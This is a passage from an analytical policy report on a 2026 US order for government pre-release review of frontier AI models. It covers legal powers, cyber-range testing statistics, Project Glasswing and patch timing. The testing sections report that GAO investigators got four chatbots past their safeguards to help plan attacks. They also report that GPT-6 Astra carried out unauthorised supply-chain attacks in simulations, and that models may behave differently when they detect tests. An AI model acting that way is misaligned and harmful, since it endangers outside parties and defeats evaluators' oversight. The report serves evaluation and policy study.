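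Hegseth carried out a different threat, designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic kept its two restrictions. On March 4, Hegseth sent the company notices of the designation under two procurement laws, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

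Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August. Her case also covered Trump's instruction that all federal agencies permanently stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth's ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company, even outside military work. She called the government's supporting record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her findings that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model.

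The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks the department considered authorised. In his reading, the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions was the kind of risk the law was meant to address.

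On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

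For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still buy it. The designation does not let the government inspect an unreleased model or block its release. It is also unclear whether officials could impose the label on a company merely for declining a review. The majority was concerned about products the military already relied on, so officials would probably have to connect the refusal to a danger in something the Pentagon buys.

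### Contracts and informal requests

The government can also ask for early access as a customer. HSF Kramer describes proposed contract terms that would give agencies free use of any AI tool they buy, and a similar clause could require sellers to submit new models for testing. A company could refuse by giving up the contract. A large developer might be able to afford that, but a smaller one that sells mainly to defence agencies might have no realistic choice.

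An informal request, like the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, is not legally binding. How much pressure it puts on a company depends on what the company thinks might happen if it refuses.

| Power | What it can require | Main limit | Use against AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | A licence before foreign nationals receive a model | Doubtful authority over remote use; none over American users | Applied to Anthropic in June 2026 |
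| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Information, including test results | Does not provide for government approval of a release | Biden's 2023 reporting duty, since revoked |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Priority for government orders; possibly acceptance of contracts and control over distribution | Largely untested beyond existing products | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026 |
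| Supply chain designation | Removal from Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work | No control over public release; two courts disagree about related designations | Applied to Anthropic in March 2026 |
| Contract terms | Whatever the seller accepts | Affects only companies that want the contract | Broad terms for government use proposed in 2026 |
| Informal request | Nothing | The company can refuse | Made to OpenAI in June 2026 |

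### Is it voluntary in name only?

No power in the table clearly lets officials take an unreleased model and test it for 30 days. The argument that the scheme is compulsory in practice rests on the consequences of refusing. HSF Kramer calls it "not-so" voluntary because a developer that stays out risks sudden export controls just as it launches a product.

Kessler's remark in July is the best evidence for this view, since he named the June order as the path companies should follow to avoid those controls. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 26 is weaker evidence. When he let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, he recorded that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter does not establish that Commerce demanded the promise,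 but Anthropic made it while it needed the department's permission.

The weakness of the legal case may not help a developer much. Anthropic sued over the supply chain label in March and waited until August for Judge Lin's full decision. In that time, a new model could already have been replaced. Courts can grant temporary relief sooner, as Lin did, but the developer would still have to fight publicly with a department whose cooperation it needs. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may work better than a lawsuit. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes on the Defense Production Act, observes that a power can provide enough leverage just by being available.

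Developers also had their own reasons to agree to testing, and had been signing agreements since 2024, before anyone threatened them with export controls. Government testers may know about attacks that a company's staff have never seen, and a bank may be more willing to buy a model that federal experts have examined. If someone sues over harm the model caused, the developer can cite the review as evidence of care. That protection is modest because the order gives participants no immunity and a company may be unable to disclose what testers found.

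Anthropic wanted the government to have legal power to block unsafe models. Rozenshtein notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in an essay days before the June letter for that power to be accompanied by outside assessments and protection against political favouritism. A company can support a binding rule because it would also apply to competitors, and still object to a private letter that applies only to itself.

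The Fable 5 case also weakens the coercion argument. Anthropic had shown the model to the government before launch and worked with officials on its risks, but Commerce restricted it anyway. If cooperation does not protect companies, they have less reason to cooperate out of fear of export controls. A clearer test of whether review is voluntary would be a developer openly declining it and releasing a powerful model on schedule, but no such case is publicly known.

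A company's decision to show the government a model is more voluntary than the decisions that follow. The earlier agreements suggest that the leading developers would probably let federal testers see new models without any threat. The government's other powers matter more when a company and officials disagree about what should happen next, such as whether to extend a delay, change the list of partners or require another round of fixes. OpenAI readily took part in testing, but when it accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, it said that this kind of process should not become normal.

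A company's freedom to decline the review also depends on its business. An export control letter could do much more harm to a developer that serves millions of foreign customers from its own servers than to one that has already published its weights.

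## How much can testers find out in thirty days?

UK AISI needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network, but designing, building and securing the network had taken five months. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests ran from November 10 to 13, 2026, before OpenAI released the model.

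Thirty days is plenty of time to run an existing test but far too little to create a new one. Testers can show within days, sometimes hours, that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that it cannot takes much longer, and they may never manage it.

### From single tasks to a simulated company

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and returns the text. Each task tests a particular skill, and a computer can mark the answer. Before April 2025 no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

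Single tasks now do little to distinguish the best models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on short network-attack tasks, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. The gap was much wider on Irregular's harder challenges.

A real attack takes dozens of steps across several machines, and a mistake at any point can end it. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, testers build a cyber range, a simulated network with its own computers, accounts and security controls. They give the model a machine connected to the network, some tools and a goal. Software called scaffolding passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the results, so the model can adjust its approach as it goes. The run ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget, which testers often set in tokens. They then reset the network and start again.

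### What takes the time

Testers first need a copy of the model with weaker safeguards, and a secure place to run it.

They then have to connect the model to the range and check that everything works. This can go quickly if they have tested the same developer's models before. Building a new range is a much larger job, and UK AISI's range still had mistakes after five months of work.

Elicitation has no natural end point. UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its results were still improving at that limit, so a larger budget or better tools might have produced a higher score. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the institute's hardest range, the institute cautioned that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed the result.

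Testers also have to repeat each run, because a model's choices are partly random. In April, Mythos Preview finished one of UK AISI's ranges in three of ten attempts, so a single attempt would probably have failed.

Finally, specialists have to work out what the model did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Even if much of that is text the model processed repeatedly, nobody could read twelve such records in full within a month. Reviewers need software to pick out the important passages, and they need experts who can tell a new technique from a lucky guess or a fault in the test.

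Experts can also disagree about what a set of scores means. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, some of them because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks. Similar scores could equally mean that both models were dangerous, so more test runs would not settle the argument.

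### UK AISI's results in 2026

The Last Ones, the network that Mythos Preview took over in April, simulates a small, weakly defended company. A takeover requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. Across all ten attempts it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once somebody had given it access.

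In May the institute reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower. The improvement on The Last Ones alone could be chance, because two equally good models would differ by at least three successes in ten about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

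UK AISI then built harder ranges. On December 1 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute had deliberately built a weak route through The Last Ones but not through Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way. The models started without login details and had to obtain a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research section, which would give them control of that section's Windows machines.

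GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. News reports emphasised GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Both models did original security research during the attack. They formed theories about how the protected services worked, tested those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

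Several conditions made the attack easier. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. It had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which a real attacker would have had to do.

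This mistake limits what the result can show about whether the models can break in from outside. It weakens the evidence about what they can do once inside much less, because they still had to defeat strong controls there without a password. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the next version of Zero Energy will test the two abilities separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

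The missing security team is a bigger gap. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the newer model was much better at attacking but not noticeably better at hiding. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helped review the range, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

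### What this means for a threshold set in the summer

American agencies had to set their classified threshold by August 1, with the models of early summer as their guide.

UK AISI's experience suggests that such a choice can quickly go out of date. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The first two Astra models both solved it. The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete without help. The doubling time for that length had fallen from eight months to less than five by February, and the strongest models since have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At one doubling every five months, the length grows about fivefold in a year.

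If the agencies had chosen a test about as hard as The Last Ones, most new frontier models would probably pass it by now. Reviewers would then have to spend time on every model that passed, including some that add little to what attackers can already do.

A test as hard as Zero Energy would have caused the opposite problem, because officials watching only for success would have had no sign that a model was getting close. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best released model in July, failed every attempt and would have fallen well short of the threshold. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about five weeks after the August deadline, would have passed every time. Counting completed steps would give earlier warning. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, which showed that a better model might finish.

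Officials also need to record time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores on Zero Energy, so a threshold based on success would not distinguish between them. But GPT-6.2 Astra completed the task for about 60% less money and in little more than a third of the time. With that model, an attacker on a fixed budget could try the same task on more than twice as many targets.

The order tells agencies to maintain the benchmark. If a replacement takes five months to build, they need to start on it well before models beat the current version.

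### What a clean result is worth

Suppose testers run a model 30 times on a range and it fails every time. It may be incapable of the attack, or it may succeed occasionally and have been unlucky. If its true chance of success in each run is *p*, and the runs do not affect each other, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

By convention, statisticians ask how large *p* could be before the observed result had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives:

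*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails a task in all 30 runs, testers can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 9.5%. To bring that limit down to about 1%, they need 300 failures in a row. Dividing three by the number of runs gives the approximate limit.

The table's last column shows how long the runs would take if testers had ten copies of the network and each run lasted 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy.

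| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Time with ten copies of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2 days |
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 days |
| 100 | 3% | 18 days |
| 300 | 1% | 53 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 18 months |

With thirty copies of the network, 300 runs would take about 18 days. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost per run, the total would be roughly $130,000, a small amount compared with the cost of developing the model. Computing time for the model is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, but testers would still need the extra copies of the network and people to examine the results.

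A 10% limit is not very reassuring. If the model really succeeds 9.5% of the time, an attacker who makes 30 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, those attempts would cost about $5,000. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, but a patient attacker could spread the attempts over many companies.

The same calculation supports much stronger conclusions from positive results. If a model succeeds in all 12 runs, its true success rate under the test conditions is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. A short review is therefore better at finding abilities than at ruling them out.

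The formula also assumes that the testers brought out the model's full ability. If they gave it poor tools, 300 failures show only that it rarely succeeds with poor tools. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did not beat any fully hardened target. By December, UK AISI had reported that the same model beat a hardened network in every completed run. The two organisations used different targets, and the router mistake helped the model, so their findings do not strictly contradict each other. But an official who had read only the first finding could easily have underestimated the model.

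### Which tests fit into a month

Capability tests fit comfortably within thirty days if the test range is ready, and some tests on real systems fit too. UK AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for security mistakes in a copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several mistakes, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The work could start quickly because the platform already existed and the staff knew it well.

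Safeguard tests can find weaknesses even faster. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They tested two of the services with a scenario about a bombing and two with one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. But the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

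GAO consulted experts and judged the resulting plans largely viable, despite some errors, such as inaccurate maps. Checking the plans took far longer than the conversations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* is dated October 16 and became public on November 18.

GAO ran only one test on each service, and it agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the companies. The investigators also filled in parts of the plans from their own experience and other sources. OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. But a few trials are enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and GAO's tests showed this for all four services.

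Developers try to find such failures before release, and a government would struggle to match the scale of their work. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours to test GPT-5.6's safeguards. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. A reviewer would need about 970 processors running day and night to do the same amount in 30 days, or more than nine months with 100 processors, and few have a budget for either. It makes more sense for the government to check the developer's methods, repeat a sample of the tests and try ideas the developer missed.

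A model that refuses most harmful requests can still fail against a determined user. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one in a series of ten would succeed 59% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts, but it shows why reviewers should ask how well a safeguard withstands repeated attempts.

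None of these tests measures how much a model helps someone carry out a harmful task in the real world. In response to the GAO report, Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO said a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. They were randomly divided into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

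The trial is better evidence about real-world help than a written biology test, because it measures what people manage to do with their hands. But so few people finished that the result is also compatible with a modest benefit. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

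The laboratory work ran from June to August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released better models. A smaller trial might fit into thirty days, but its results would be even less certain. Governments can still use such trials to learn how well quick tests predict real-world help, then rely on the quick tests during a review.

| Work | Time needed | Fits into 30 days? |
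|---|---|---|
| Twelve runs on Zero Energy | 4 days | Yes |
| Building Zero Energy | 5 months | No |
| UK AISI's search of its own platform | 2 weeks | Yes |
| Getting past one chatbot's safeguards, by GAO | Under 12 hours | Yes, but checking and publishing the results took months |
| OpenAI's safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 | 700,000 GPU-hours | Only with about 970 processors |
| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | June to August 2025, with results the following February | No |

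### What extra days cannot fix

A longer window would allow more runs and better elicitation, but it would help much less with a model that recognises tests. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, 300 runs on the same artificial network measure its test behaviour more precisely without showing how it behaves with customers.

Making tests more realistic helps, though it can be dangerous. After several AI systems attacked real outside targets during cyber evaluations, UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same. It used other language models to simulate the whole scenario, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could cause harm (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

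If the model suspected it was in a simulation, it might have behaved better than usual because it expected somebody to be watching, or worse because it judged that nothing was real. Running the same simulation for another month would not show which. Records of the model's behaviour in real work, such as the developer's internal use, would be more helpful.

A model's abilities can also grow after the review, as customers give it better tools and larger budgets. UK AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI did not test how much a human expert working with the models could add. With extra days, reviewers could try more existing tools, but not tools built later. This is a reason to test again after release, especially when a new tool becomes popular.

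Some failures appear only when a large number of people use the model. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 100,000 conversations of a certain kind. Testers who hold 10,000 such conversations have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one failure. A service that handles ten million of them a day would have about 100 failures daily.

With automation, testers can run more conversations, but they still have to think of the situations in which a safeguard might fail. The public brings many more purposes, languages and levels of patience than any test team. Claude Fable 5 underwent thousands of hours of testing before launch, yet Amazon's researchers found a bypass within days. Monitoring by the developer after release, and a way for outsiders to report problems, are better suited to finding these failures.

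### Warning without certification

Supporters of pre-release review can accept these limits and still defend it. A month is too short to certify that a model is safe, but a review can be worthwhile if testers find something the developer or the government did not know. One working attack is enough, and testers can report it before measuring how often it succeeds.

Early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software for its customers, helped CAISI's specialists understand how the system worked. They later tested the released version and found two security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws, but they then combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have taken over the computer systems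 the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites.

This case supports the argument, with one qualification. The government testers found a serious problem that OpenAI had missed, but only after release. Early access prepared them to find it, and they would have missed it if their review had ended on launch day.

UK AISI's simulations of unauthorised attacks are stronger evidence for testing before release. The institute ran them before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and found a worrying change from earlier models. A developer that receives such a finding in time can add monitoring or restrict the model's tools. Customers who might have taken their own precautions had to wait for the full report, which was not public until September 28, 25 days after the launch.

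The main danger of this approach is that people will treat a completed review as a safety certificate anyway. News outlets did something similar when they reported that officials had "cleared" GPT-5.6. Reviewers can make this mistake less likely by describing exactly what they did. For example, they could write, "The model failed all 30 attempts on this network, with this budget and these tools, so a success rate of up to about 10% remains possible." That is less satisfying than "the model passed", but it helps a bank or a hospital judge how much protection it still needs.

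## What does a month of delay buy, and what does it cost?

Supporters say the main benefit of a delay is time. If defenders get a powerful model before attackers do, they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026), an essay from the day Trump signed the order, makes this case.

The best evidence on how well a delay works comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. Glasswing is more like the order's partner phase than the government's thirty-day window, and its first members have had the model for months.

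### What Project Glasswing found, and what got fixed

About 50 organisations joined at the start. Anthropic reported that by May 22 it and these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

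These companies control their own code and employ people to fix it. Open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, often depends on volunteers, and fixes have been much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

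| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

People are the bottleneck at nearly every step. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic sends other reports to maintainers unchecked, sometimes when the maintainers ask for them that way. Some maintainers had already asked the company in the spring to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

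Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck doubts that the results match the publicity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found only 217 fixed flaws in the public ledger behind Anthropic's totals, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 in roughly the same period, so the ledger probably omits many fixes, but outsiders can't easily check the higher figure.

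Severity is also uncertain. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

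The 94% confirmation rate contradicts Stenberg's experience less directly than it seems to. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate covers only findings that a security firm has reviewed, and that it includes duplicates and flaws a maintainer will not fix. The rate therefore gives little indication of how many of the 37,966 possible flaws are new, serious and worth a volunteer's time.

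In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Mozilla's results suggest that he overstates the first point, although its two tests covered different versions of Firefox and may have involved different amounts of effort. Delaying one model gains little if attackers can find the same flaws with another. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* points out that the company sells a security product that protects against the threat it describes.

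Glasswing shows fairly clearly that early access helps well-staffed organisations find and repair flaws. For open-source software, the head start has so far mostly produced a backlog of unrepaired flaws.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The government is addressing that queue through GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury-led clearinghouse. It was already running when officials announced it in July, with open-source providers taking part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the clearinghouse had begun receiving information on flaws and ranking patches by urgency.

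These accounts describe the clearinghouse's activity but don't show how many flaws it has closed. A useful measure would be how long it takes to produce a working patch after the clearinghouse receives a report, compared with how long it takes when flaws are reported directly to maintainers.

Banks have a reason to be cautious about sharing security flaws with the clearinghouse. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* reports that the Treasury had promised banks that the results of their security scans would stay private and away from regulators, but that the clearinghouse exists to share findings across government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, told the newspaper that the biggest risk was sharing sensitive flaws without knowing who would see them or how they could be used. If banks hold back their worst flaws, the clearinghouse will have the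 least information about the most serious problems.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 71% of websites. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, with help from an AI model, found two flaws in it that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. PHP's developers prepared a fix and planned to release it to everyone at once, after a period of secrecy that security specialists call an embargo.

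The embargo failed. *PHP2Shell* (2026), by Fastly, a company that carries and protects web traffic, gives the timeline in UTC. The flaws' identification numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 on October 20, without technical details. PHP moved the release forward by a day. At about 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of a working attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The first scanning tool named after the flaws appeared at 03:59 the next morning, eight hours after the video and ten hours before the official fix.

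By the time PHP released the fix at 14:00, more than 100 internet addresses had used such tools. Not all of them belonged to attackers, since about a third of the traffic that Fastly stored was labeled as defensive checks. But Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the fix, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

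Many website owners were slow to install the fix or could not get one. Nearly a week later, 32.5 million PHP services still reported vulnerable versions. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that about 24 million of the 43 million services that reveal their version run releases so old that PHP issued no finished update for them. The true number of vulnerable services could be higher, because many hide their version, or lower, because some Linux suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number.

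The damage was smaller than many people had feared. Around three weeks after the fix, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). The flaws were hard to exploit on ordinary servers. But Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used them to enter a network affiliated with the US government. The precautions also took London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia offline.

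So attackers can begin trying within hours, but an attempt is far from a mass break-in. PHP's earlier history matters more for a policy of delay. Developers had known since 2024 about the underlying problem, which involved how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and work on the problem "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months", according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). Two more engineers would probably have helped PHP more than another 30 days of warning.

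On November 17 Calif had to disclose a serious flaw in Java, another widely used programming language, ahead of schedule because news of it had also leaked. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Java's developers released fixes the same afternoon.

### How many flaws does a month of warning close?

A simple model helps to compare windows of different lengths. It is only an illustration. Suppose flaws take 60 days on average to patch once defenders know about them, and an unpatched flaw has the same chance of getting a fix every day. The share closed after *t* days is:

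1 − e^(−*t*/60)

For 30 days this gives 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. For 90 days it gives 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%. Tripling the warning only about doubles the number of fixes, because fewer flaws remain as time passes.

The result depends heavily on the 60-day average, which Anthropic's open-source totals suggest is too optimistic for volunteer maintainers. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22. With a 60-day average, maintainers would have patched about 1,490 of them by November 2. They had patched only 629 by then, including some flaws reported after May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, the average would be around 330 days. False alarms, duplicates and fixes that Anthropic missed would make the true average shorter, and patches for later reports would make it longer.

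The model also treats a repair as one step, but in practice somebody has to write the patch and then users have to install it. If each step takes 30 days on average, the average total is still 60 days, but few repairs finish both steps in the first month.

| Days of warning | One step, 60-day average | Two steps, 30 days each | One step, 330-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| 30 | 39% | 26% | 9% |
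| 90 | 78% | 80% | 24% |
| 180 | 95% | 98% | 42% |

People don't install patches at a constant rate. IPinfo, which collects data on internet addresses, followed 87,865 websites after the PHP fix. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) reports that on networks where a hosting company installs updates for its customers, 96% of sites showed a fixed version within two days. On cloud networks, where owners have to install updates themselves, the figure was 12.5% after two days and 22.7% after two weeks. If owners had kept patching 12.5% of the remaining sites every two days, it would have reached 61% after two weeks. The attentive owners patched at once and most of the others didn't patch within the two weeks, so extra days would have gained little.

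Patches can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see what changed. Google found at least one operation in which AI turns a newly released patch into a working attack with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This limits what a secret head start can achieve, because software makers can use it to write and test repairs, but most users can install them only after release, when attackers can study them too.

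IPinfo notes that the main US database of software flaws added more than 17,000 entries a month in October and November 2026, compared with about 4,000 a month in 2025. The same maintainers have to deal with all of them, so the average repair time may rise just as the warning begins. Hurrying is also risky, because a patch can break a working system. In November the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the NSA's internal network.

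Finally, the model measures time from when defenders learn about a flaw, and during the government's 30 days partners learn only what federal testers pass on. The industry normally gives a software maker 90 days before publishing a flaw, so even a maker told on the first day might still be fixing it when the AI model is released.

### Who gets the head start?

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, but the order gives no criteria and, as Just Security notes, doesn't define the term. Anthropic has explained its own choices in more detail. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new members work in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications, and that each must meet security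 requirements before it gets access. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That is a sensible use of a small number of places. A company that maintains software for thousands of others can protect all of them with one repair, and in IPinfo's figures a fix spreads much faster when one company installs it for everybody. But the approach favours large organisations. The PHP Foundation, whose software reaches most of the web, has one full-time employee and might struggle to meet the security requirements or deal with what the model found.

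Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. If the number is 200,000, 200 partners would be one in a thousand of them. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Most of these buy their software, so they would gain more from having their suppliers in the programme than from scanning code themselves.

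The lack of criteria also creates room for favouritism, as Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned in June. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* raised the fear that early access would go to companies that support the administration. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) says the secret benchmark makes this worse if developers cannot tell in advance which abilities will bring a model into the scheme or which partners will qualify.

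The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives the fear some basis, but there is much less evidence about partner selection. The public accounts of GPT-5.6's limited launch mention no company that officials kept out, though an excluded company might not have known who made the decision.

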